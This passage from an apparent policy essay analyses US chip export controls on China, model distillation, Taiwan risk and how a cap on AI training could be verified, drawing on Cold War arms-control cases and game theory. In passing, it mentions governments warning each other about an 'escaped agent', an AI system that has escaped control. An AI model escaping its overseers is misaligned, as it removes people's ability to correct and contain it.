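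| Export | Rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips up to the level of the H200 and MI325X, to buyers in China | License decided case by case |
| Faster chips, such as Blackwell, to buyers in China | License normally refused |
| Advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | License normally refused |
| Chips for data centers abroad that rent Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | License required since November 19 |

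To sell H200s to China, a company must certify that it will ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers, and that the sale won't delay American orders. The buyer must prevent military and other prohibited users from using the chips, including remotely, and an American laboratory tests samples from each shipment. President Trump also attached a 25 percent fee for the US government, according to JD Supra. None of these conditions covers how the buyer tests its models for danger.

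Officials defend both the ban and the exceptions to it as ways to stay ahead. The January rule is meant to keep China's computing capability below America's. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that permitting H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by May 11 the bureau had approved 879,868 chips under these exceptions for companies with Chinese ties. That is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and the approved chips would have about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. But Nvidia described its actual shipments as limited, and by mid-November it had stopped them.

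Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule limits the total computing power that a data center and any linked sites can provide to Chinese-owned companies. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At that level, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 38 days and one of 10^26 FLOP more than ten years. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license.

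The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening the controls while he led the AI dialogue with China. The day after the summit, he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

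### The machines that make the chips

Congress may go further. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so officials could no longer make exceptions. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China.

The MATCH Act's main target is ASML. The Dutch government has never let the company sell its most advanced machines to China, but Chinese factories use its older ones to make AI chips for Huawei and others. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would bar the company from selling machines to Chinese chipmakers or servicing the ones they have, which could cost it as much as $9 billion in sales. The servicing ban might hurt China sooner than the sales ban, because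 factories need spare parts and engineers to keep their existing machines running.

European governments object to Washington deciding what European companies may export. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

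The MATCH Act is not yet law. Congressional leaders want to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego considers it too broad and says it may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### Whether the controls buy time for safety

Anthropic argues in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) that controls can slow China and leave time for safety work. A developer whose closest rival is nine months behind can spend six months testing a model and still release it first, but it would lose its lead by running the same tests if the rival were only two months behind.

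There is decent evidence that the controls slow China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, about twice the number of AI cards Chinese companies supplied domestically in 2025. The sellers may have inflated their requests, but buyers probably wouldn't have wanted so many chips if they could get enough good ones at home.

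There is little evidence for the other half of the argument, that developers would use the extra time for safety. An American company's closest rival is usually another American company, and export controls don't slow that rival. Developers would use the extra months for safety only if something else, such as a law or an agreement among the companies, made them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the policy it recommends.

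Even if the time gained is used well, the controls could convince Beijing that it is about to fall behind for good, which would strengthen the motive for preventive attack that Jervis described. Nobody has measured whether that danger outweighs the benefit of more careful testing.

### How ability crosses borders without chips

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects its answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it would with any other text. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters, and an ordinary customer account is enough to begin.

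DeepSeek demonstrated the method on models that anyone can download. In January 2025 it trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model by reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47 percent.

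The copying takes very little compute. Training uses about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the total would be

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 800,000 × 5,000 × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do that in three days. But Alibaba had already used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, over 2,000 times as much compute. Distillation can replace some of the compute-intensive later training, but the developer still needs chips to train a good starting model and to serve the finished one to customers.

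On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

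Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls protect less of the American lead than their supporters hope. But Chinese progress would also depend on American companies releasing better models to copy, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too.

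American companies can respond by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding their models' reasoning or keeping their best models private. Each step would also make it harder for Chinese researchers to test American models for danger.

### Chips that only China can count

Export controls encourage China to make its own chips, which an American tracking system would miss, but they are only part of the cause. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced plans to become more self-sufficient in 2015, years before Washington restricted AI chips in October 2022. In 2025, after the Trump administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 and then allowed them again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The controls strengthened China's existing policy by making American supply unreliable, so lifting them now would probably not persuade Beijing to depend on Nvidia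 again.

Export controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese ones, but controls on chipmaking machines make Chinese chips harder to produce. If tracking were all that mattered, Washington would sell China traceable chips and withhold the machines needed to make others. Beijing would reasonably see that as an attempt to keep China dependent, and Chinese engineers would work harder on their own machines.

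China's domestic chip production would do less harm to a tracking system that both countries ran. China has few factories able to make advanced AI chips, and inspectors could register chips there as they would at TSMC. As China makes more of its own chips, Washington loses the ability to track them without China's consent.

### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Some critics argue that export controls make an attack on the island more likely. In the terms Jervis used, a government that considers only its own gains and losses will find war attractive when

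value of winning × chance of winning − cost of war > value of continued peace

The controls could affect how much China would lose in a war, because fighting would probably stop TSMC's production. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, China stood to lose them along with everyone else. Under US pressure, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in late 2024, so China now has less to lose. The controls might also make continued peace less valuable to China if its leaders expected American AI to become decisive within a few years.

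Both effects may be small. China still buys huge numbers of other chips from Taiwan, and a war would bring sanctions, lost trade and many deaths whatever happened to TSMC. Capturing TSMC's factories wouldn't help China much either, because they depend on foreign machines, chemicals and software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan.

The most worrying precedent is the American oil embargo of 1941. Japan got most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina. Japanese planners expected their reserves to last about two years at most. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The conflict predated the embargo, but the embargo gave Japan a reason to act before its oil ran out.

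A country short of AI chips is less desperate than a navy short of oil. China's forces can fight without the newest chips, and its factories make more chips each year. Japan could also expect to use the oil fields it captured, but China could not expect to use TSMC's factories if it captured them.

No public evidence shows that the controls have changed Beijing's plans for Taiwan. China claimed Taiwan decades before the AI industry existed, and it held large military exercises in August 2022, two months before the first major chip controls. There is also no good evidence that denying China chips weakens its forces enough to prevent a war. A military could run many useful models on a small fraction of the chips China already has.

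### Four options

Washington could drop the controls. The best argument for this is that they turn trade into a security conflict without preventing China from building powerful AI. Beijing has called the bills now before Congress a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it can retaliate. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals required for many weapons and electronic devices.

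But lifting the controls would let Chinese companies buy far more computing power without declaring how they used it. Two equally matched countries might also race harder than a leader and a follower. The closest thing to a test of lifting the controls is the partial opening to H200 sales in January. Relations improved in 2026, but the two governments also agreed to a trade truce and held three summits, so the opening may have contributed little.

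Keeping the controls while negotiating is closest to what Washington does now. This approach is known to work, at least for modest measures. The two governments agreed on the incident channel with the controls in place, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new rule on remote access. Ng describes both leaders as upbeat there despite the friction over chips. A government can warn a rival about an escaped agent, or compare ways of testing models with it, without buying its chips.

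This approach would work less well for inspections. Beijing has little reason to show American inspectors how many chips it has, or where its factories struggle, while Washington is looking for ways to cut off more of China's supplies. And if Washington tightened the controls after every round of talks, Chinese officials who favored cooperation could not point to anything China had gained from it.

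The United States and China could instead apply joint controls to everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would replace American controls against China with joint rules against the spread of dangerous AI to third parties. Rivals have cooperated in this way before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. The Soviet Union and the United States remained enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. A cap on training would probably need a shared rule on AI chips, which would bind both governments equally.

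Other countries would object to the United States and China deciding how much computing power everyone else may have. India rejected the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as discriminatory, and European governments are already resisting the MATCH Act, even though the United States is their ally. China would also have to give up some of its own chip exports. Rules about chips would miss much of the spread of AI capabilities unless they also covered distillation and the publication of powerful models.

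The remaining option is to trade the controls for verified limits, offering Beijing something it wants in return for inspections it would otherwise refuse. The two governments have already bargained this way over trade. In November 2025 the United States suspended its expanded blacklist, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls. The American suspension lasts until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and the wider truce, since extended, runs to January 10, 2027.

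Such a trade must account for the risk that China could expel inspectors in a day, and the United States could not take back chips it had already sold. Selling in small batches would limit the damage. For example, Washington might sell 50,000 H200s to declared sites and release the next batch only after inspectors had confirmed where the first was and how its owners were using it. Even that batch would be a serious risk, because if China broke the deal, it could use the chips to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

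Renting would be safer, because the owner of a data center in Malaysia can disconnect a customer. The November rule lets Washington offer this, since it requires a license for large rentals rather than banning them. A license could require the customer to declare its training runs and let the data center measure them. Chinese companies would be reluctant to train their best models on machines that Washington could order shut off, but some might accept that risk to use Blackwell chips.

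The offer will lose value as China makes better chips of its own. Congress may also limit it by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would prevent negotiators from offering Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, however much access China was willing to give inspectors.

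## The objection that a rival would exploit restraint

Trading chips for inspections would leave Washington exposed if Beijing took the chips and then broke the deal. Some American analysts expect any agreement on AI to end that way. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank long skeptical of arms control. Michaela Dodge is a scholar there, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

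Dodge and Hochberg write that China wants limits on AI partly "because Beijing intends to cheat". Their argument rests on four separate claims. The first is that American law would hold US companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. The second is that slowing both countries helps whichever one is behind. The third is that AI is a general technology, so it can't be counted and capped as missiles were. The fourth, which the strategist Colin Gray also argued, is that agreements between hostile powers fail for political reasons. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips and move as fast as it can.

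### American law and Chinese law

The claim about law is partly right. Congress would cap American companies' training runs by statute, and judges would enforce the cap with fines. An American engineer who saw a violation could report it to a prosecutor, a newspaper or a senator, while a Chinese engineer would have far fewer places to report one.

But Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" during the Cold War. In February 1970 President Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons. CIA officers quietly kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people, and still had it when the treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. A Senate committee exposed them later that year. The case shows that an American agency can break a rule, but also that American institutions are fairly good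 at detecting violations.

Chinese courts are weak, but the Communist Party can enforce rules it cares about. When Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, Nvidia's sales suffered. A large Chinese developer would be unlikely to break a national cap on its own, so a serious violation would probably be the leadership's decision. Washington would therefore need to know what the leadership could gain by cheating and how likely it would be to get caught.

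### How Soviet cheating came to light

Dodge and Hochberg cite the Soviet Union's "extremely poor track record" but describe no specific cases. Two of the best-documented violations became known in very different ways.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its program and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that supposedly made civilian medicines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. American analysts suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned how large the program was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad,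 defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The other case was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also from 1972, allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one deep inside could help guide missile defenses. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border. American satellites spotted it in 1983, while it was under construction. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States refused to conclude new treaties on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that it broke the treaty. The Soviet Union tore it down before it ever operated.

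Moscow cheated on both treaties, so Dodge and Hochberg are right to expect that a rival might. But the radar was enormous, stood in the open and took years to build, while the biological program used ordinary-looking laboratories under a treaty that gave no one the right to inspect them. A 100-megawatt data center is like the radar in these respects, while a few thousand chips in a warehouse or an algorithm on a laptop would be more like the laboratories.

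American officials accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, and the Soviet program never gave Moscow a usable advantage over a country with nuclear weapons. A secret AI model might be worth much more to a cheater, so it would be reckless to wait 17 years for a defector to reveal it.

Dodge and Hochberg's other example is Germany, whose neighbors knew it was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it. This is a serious warning, because detecting a violation protects a government only if it is willing to respond. The US response to the Krasnoyarsk radar worked without a threat of force because the Soviet Union wanted the next treaty more than the radar.

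### How much of the lead a cap would give away

If a cap stopped American developers from advancing while Chinese developers caught up, the United States would lose any lead it had. The size of that lead depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best that companies sell. On December 3 the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better downloadable model.

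Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months in general ability for early 2026, and six to seven months in hacking. An older Epoch AI comparison of all Chinese and American models since 2023 found an average gap of seven months and a minimum of four. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, puts the lead at about six months. All the measured gaps leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and that Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models.

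A cap near the size of today's largest runs would therefore put three to seven months of progress at risk, plus whatever further lead the United States might have gained without the cap. That loss would matter, but the United States would keep its lead in computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about seven copies for every Chinese one.

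In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one and argues that this is the real American edge, so Washington has room to slow down. He also says the argument could fail if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart. If five American companies shared their country's 72 percent equally, each would have only about 1.4 times as much as all of China.

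The compute lead also matters for the alternative that Dodge and Hochberg prefer. They cite estimates that the West's hold on critical technologies such as chipmaking tools has a half-life of five to ten years. If that is right, denying China chips is also a temporary policy, and the United States will have less to bargain with the longer it waits.

### How many hidden chips are too many

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as something inspectors can count. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They are right that an inventory of chips would not show how a model is used, and a cap on training would not control every use.

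They are less convincing when they extend the argument to computing power itself. Their own remedy is strict control of hardware, of rented computing and of "the chips already in the wild", which requires someone to know where the chips are. They support the claim that enforcement is impossible with cases of smuggling and remote access, then recommend a policy that those same leaks would weaken. (They disclose that the AI model Claude drafted most of the section containing these arguments.)

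A more useful version of their objection concerns breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking an agreement fast enough to gain a lead before the other side can respond. How long a secret training run takes depends on how many chips the cheater has hidden:

days needed = size of run ÷ (hidden chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

If each chip again runs at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP per second, ten thousand chips would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about three days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

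| Hidden chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |

Suppose the two governments would need 90 days from the start of a secret run to discover it, confirm it and respond. They could then tolerate at most about 320 hidden chips with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 32,000 with a cap of 10^26, and about 320,000 with a cap of 10^27.

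Chinese production indicates how hard those standards would be to meet. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about 76 percent of the performance of an H100, so about 13,000 of them, or 1.5 percent of the total, would match the 10,000 chips in the example. To enforce the lowest cap, inspectors could miss no more than one in 2,000 of these chips, compared with about one in 20 for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. They would also have to track older Huawei chips, other Chinese brands and smuggled American ones.

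Satellites alone could not verify a limit on chips. Cottier and Bye used images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Their best estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. A cheater could add 10,000 chips to a known site and stay well within the margin of error. Finding them would require counting the chips inside the building.

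The time inspectors have matters as much as the number of hidden chips. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to find a stock of 10,000 chips before the run began. The run would reach the cap in three days, which is too short for governments to agree that something is wrong. Building a secret site usually takes months and involves suppliers and electricians, which gives informers a chance to notice. There would be no such warning if a government hid chips before signing. If training methods improved threefold a year, the number of chips that inspectors could overlook would fall from 32,000 in the first year to about 11,000 in the second and 3,600 in the third.

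A high cap also lets honest countries train large models openly, so a cheater would need a lot of hidden computation to get ahead of them. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and 10,000 hidden chips would need four years to match that.

### Can enemies agree on anything that matters?

Gray argues in his book *House of Cards* that countries that might fight each other need arms control, but their hostility stops them from accepting limits that matter. Friendly countries could easily accept such limits but don't need them. This argument would apply even if inspectors could find every chip.

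The events of May 1972 are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this claim. Early that month Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors, which Soviet ships were using to supply an ally at war with the United States. Less than three weeks later he signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow, along with the first limits on strategic missiles.

Gray's supporters can fairly reply that the missile agreement did not restrict what both governments cared about most. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads per missile, and both sides added thousands of warheads over the next decade. By this reasoning, the United States and China might sign a cap on training only if it was too high to constrain them or left them a better way to gain the same ability.

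Gray's forecast that hostile powers never accept meaningful limits is plausible, and it should lower hopes for a strict cap. But it conflicts with the fear that China would exploit one. If Gray is right, China would not sign a meaningful limit and then break it while the United States obeyed. The remaining danger would be a vague agreement that American judges read strictly and Chinese officials read loosely, which is a reason for precise drafting. Gray's argument also has little force against measures such as an incident channel, which two countries can want because they are enemies.

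### When cheating pays

The tables below use game theory to show what the disagreement is about. The first number in each cell is how much the United States values the outcome, and the second is how much China values it. In the first table, each country likes mutual restraint best.

| | China keeps the deal | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps the deal | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US cheats | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

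Neither country gains by cheating an honest partner, since it would get 3 instead of 4. But a country that expects the other to cheat should cheat too, since it would get 2 instead of 1. If *q* is the chance that the other side keeps the deal, keeping it is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and cheating is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so keeping it is better only if *q* is above 50 percent. An American government as sure of Chinese cheating as Dodge and Hochberg are would cheat or refuse to sign, even if both countries would have preferred to comply.

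In the second table, the best outcome for each country is to cheat while the other keeps the deal.

| | China keeps the deal | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US cheats | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country now does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 2, though both would rather have 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dodge and Hochberg describe the same situation, except that they expect only China to cheat.

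The odds of detection can move a country from the second table to the first. Suppose a cheater that inspectors catch in time gets 2, because the deal collapses and both countries race. If the chance of that is *d*, cheating an honest partner is worth

4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 4 − 2*d*

which is less than 3 when *d* is above 50 percent. Inspectors with a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret run would have about a 63 percent chance of catching one that lasted 290 days, but only a 1 percent chance of catching one that lasted three. The same inspectors could therefore deter cheating under a cap of 10^26 FLOP and be nearly useless under a cap of 10^24, if the cheater had 10,000 hidden chips.

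A government that believes cheating would give it a decisive lead, however, is harder to deter. If it thought successful cheating would win the whole contest, and valued that at 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need an 87.5 percent chance of catching the cheating. A 20 percent chance of detection each month would be just enough over the 290-day run.

Analysts disagree about whether such a lead is possible. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain one. It could then break any earlier promise, since nobody would be strong enough to punish it, and rivals who foresaw this might attack first. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, mainly because disabling another country's nuclear forces is difficult. The reader's estimate seems closer to the truth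 for any lead of a few months, but the tables depend on what leaders believe.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that leaders have no good basis for confidence either way. They don't know which research will succeed, how new weapons would perform in a war or what their rivals have stolen. The Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon, for example, went undetected inside American infrastructure for years. This uncertainty is a good argument against betting everything on a race, but a weaker one for restraint, because an uncertain government may want a secret program as insurance.

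Fear of catastrophe can make cheating unattractive even when it would go undetected. Suppose a secret run has a 10 percent chance of ending in a disaster that the cheater would value at −20. In the second table, cheating successfully would then be worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 1.6, less than the 3 for keeping the deal. This only deters a government that fears its own model. A government that trusts its own engineers and worries only about the rival's would still want to cheat. Joint testing could help by showing officials in both countries how their own models fail.

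### Small steps and the means to restart

The usual reply is to limit what each side can lose at any one time. Schelling recommended breaking a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side could test the other's good faith at little risk. A first agreement might suspend training runs above a certain size for 30 days. If China cheated and kept improving at its usual pace while American training stood still, the United States would lose about a third of a three-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month lead.

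Repetition also reduces the incentive to cheat. In the second table, cheating an honest partner gains one point now. If the partner responds by ending its own restraint, the cheater gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. The first of those rounds cancels the gain, and each one after it adds a point to the cheater's net loss. This kind of reciprocity fails if one round of cheating can decide the contest, so the early steps have to be small.

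Reciprocity sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed during the Cold War. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and within two months the superpowers had signed a treaty banning such tests. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the Soviets went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States could detect a Soviet atmospheric test within days but had no comparable way to detect weapons work inside Soviet laboratories.

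The unsigned pause in nuclear testing that Schelling admired in 1960 ended the way Dodge and Hochberg would expect. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, after months of secret preparation, and exploded dozens of bombs that autumn, including the most powerful ever built. The United States needed almost eight months to begin its own full series of atmospheric tests. When Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the 1963 treaty, he promised to keep American laboratories and test sites ready so that the country would not be caught unprepared again.

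A right to withdraw from an AI agreement would likewise be of little use without the means to restart quickly. The United States is well placed to do so, because a cap would leave its chips in place, serving customers. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 hidden chips would take China about 290 days. Cottier and Bye put Colossus 2 at about 14 times Horinger's capacity, enough to complete a run of the same size in about 25 days. This makes imperfect inspections easier to accept, because Washington could discover the violation as late as about the 265th day and still catch up, provided that an American developer had kept its data, code and engineers ready.

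### The same objection from Beijing

China has no equivalent insurance against an American breakout. If the United States broke out, it could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days, while Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, would need nearly a year. China could link several sites, but it would still be far slower. Based on these run times, Chinese planners have more reason than American ones to fear that a rival would exploit their restraint.

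Chinese officials could also object that a cap would make the American lead permanent. Chinese companies might match the size of American training runs, but the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power for running its models. A cap would not narrow that gap, and American export controls would help preserve it. Dodge and Hochberg say openly that they want "asymmetric advantage for Washington", and a suspicious Chinese official would expect any American proposal to have that aim.

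Beijing has historical reasons for suspicion. China denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud meant to protect the monopoly of countries that already had the bomb. During the test ban negotiations, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about taking joint action, or accepting American action, to stop China from getting one. Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

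China's later record also undercuts the claim that a country wants limits because it is behind. China has repeatedly refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States first came down to China's level, at a time when the American stockpile was more than ten times as large. A weaker power can see a limit as a way to catch up, but China has seen nuclear limits as a way of locking in its weakness.

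China also has reasons to fear inspections. A small arsenal is safer if the enemy doesn't know where it is, and Chinese strategists have long regarded transparency as something strong states ask of weak ones. Chinese officials might also suspect that a count of their chips would help Washington tighten its export controls. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gives that suspicion some basis.

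There is less evidence about what Chinese officials think of limits on AI, since neither government has proposed a cap. Some commentators are scornful. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) mocks American companies for urging everyone to slow down while they release one flagship model after another, and treats their complaints about distillation as moral posturing. This is one technology columnist's view, but Chinese negotiators could easily draw the same contrast between what the companies say and what they do.

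American and Chinese skeptics cannot both be right that the same cap would favor the other side over the same period, but both may believe it, and that could be enough to prevent an agreement. Washington could answer Beijing's complaint by opening American sites to inspection first, or by counting the compute used to run models toward the cap as well as the compute used to train them. The two countries could also limit how many chips either may link together for training. A limit equivalent to about 160,000 H100s would stretch a run of 10^27 FLOP to six months in both countries. It would remove the threat of a sudden American breakout, but also the ability to restart quickly, which lets Washington tolerate inspections that miss some chips.
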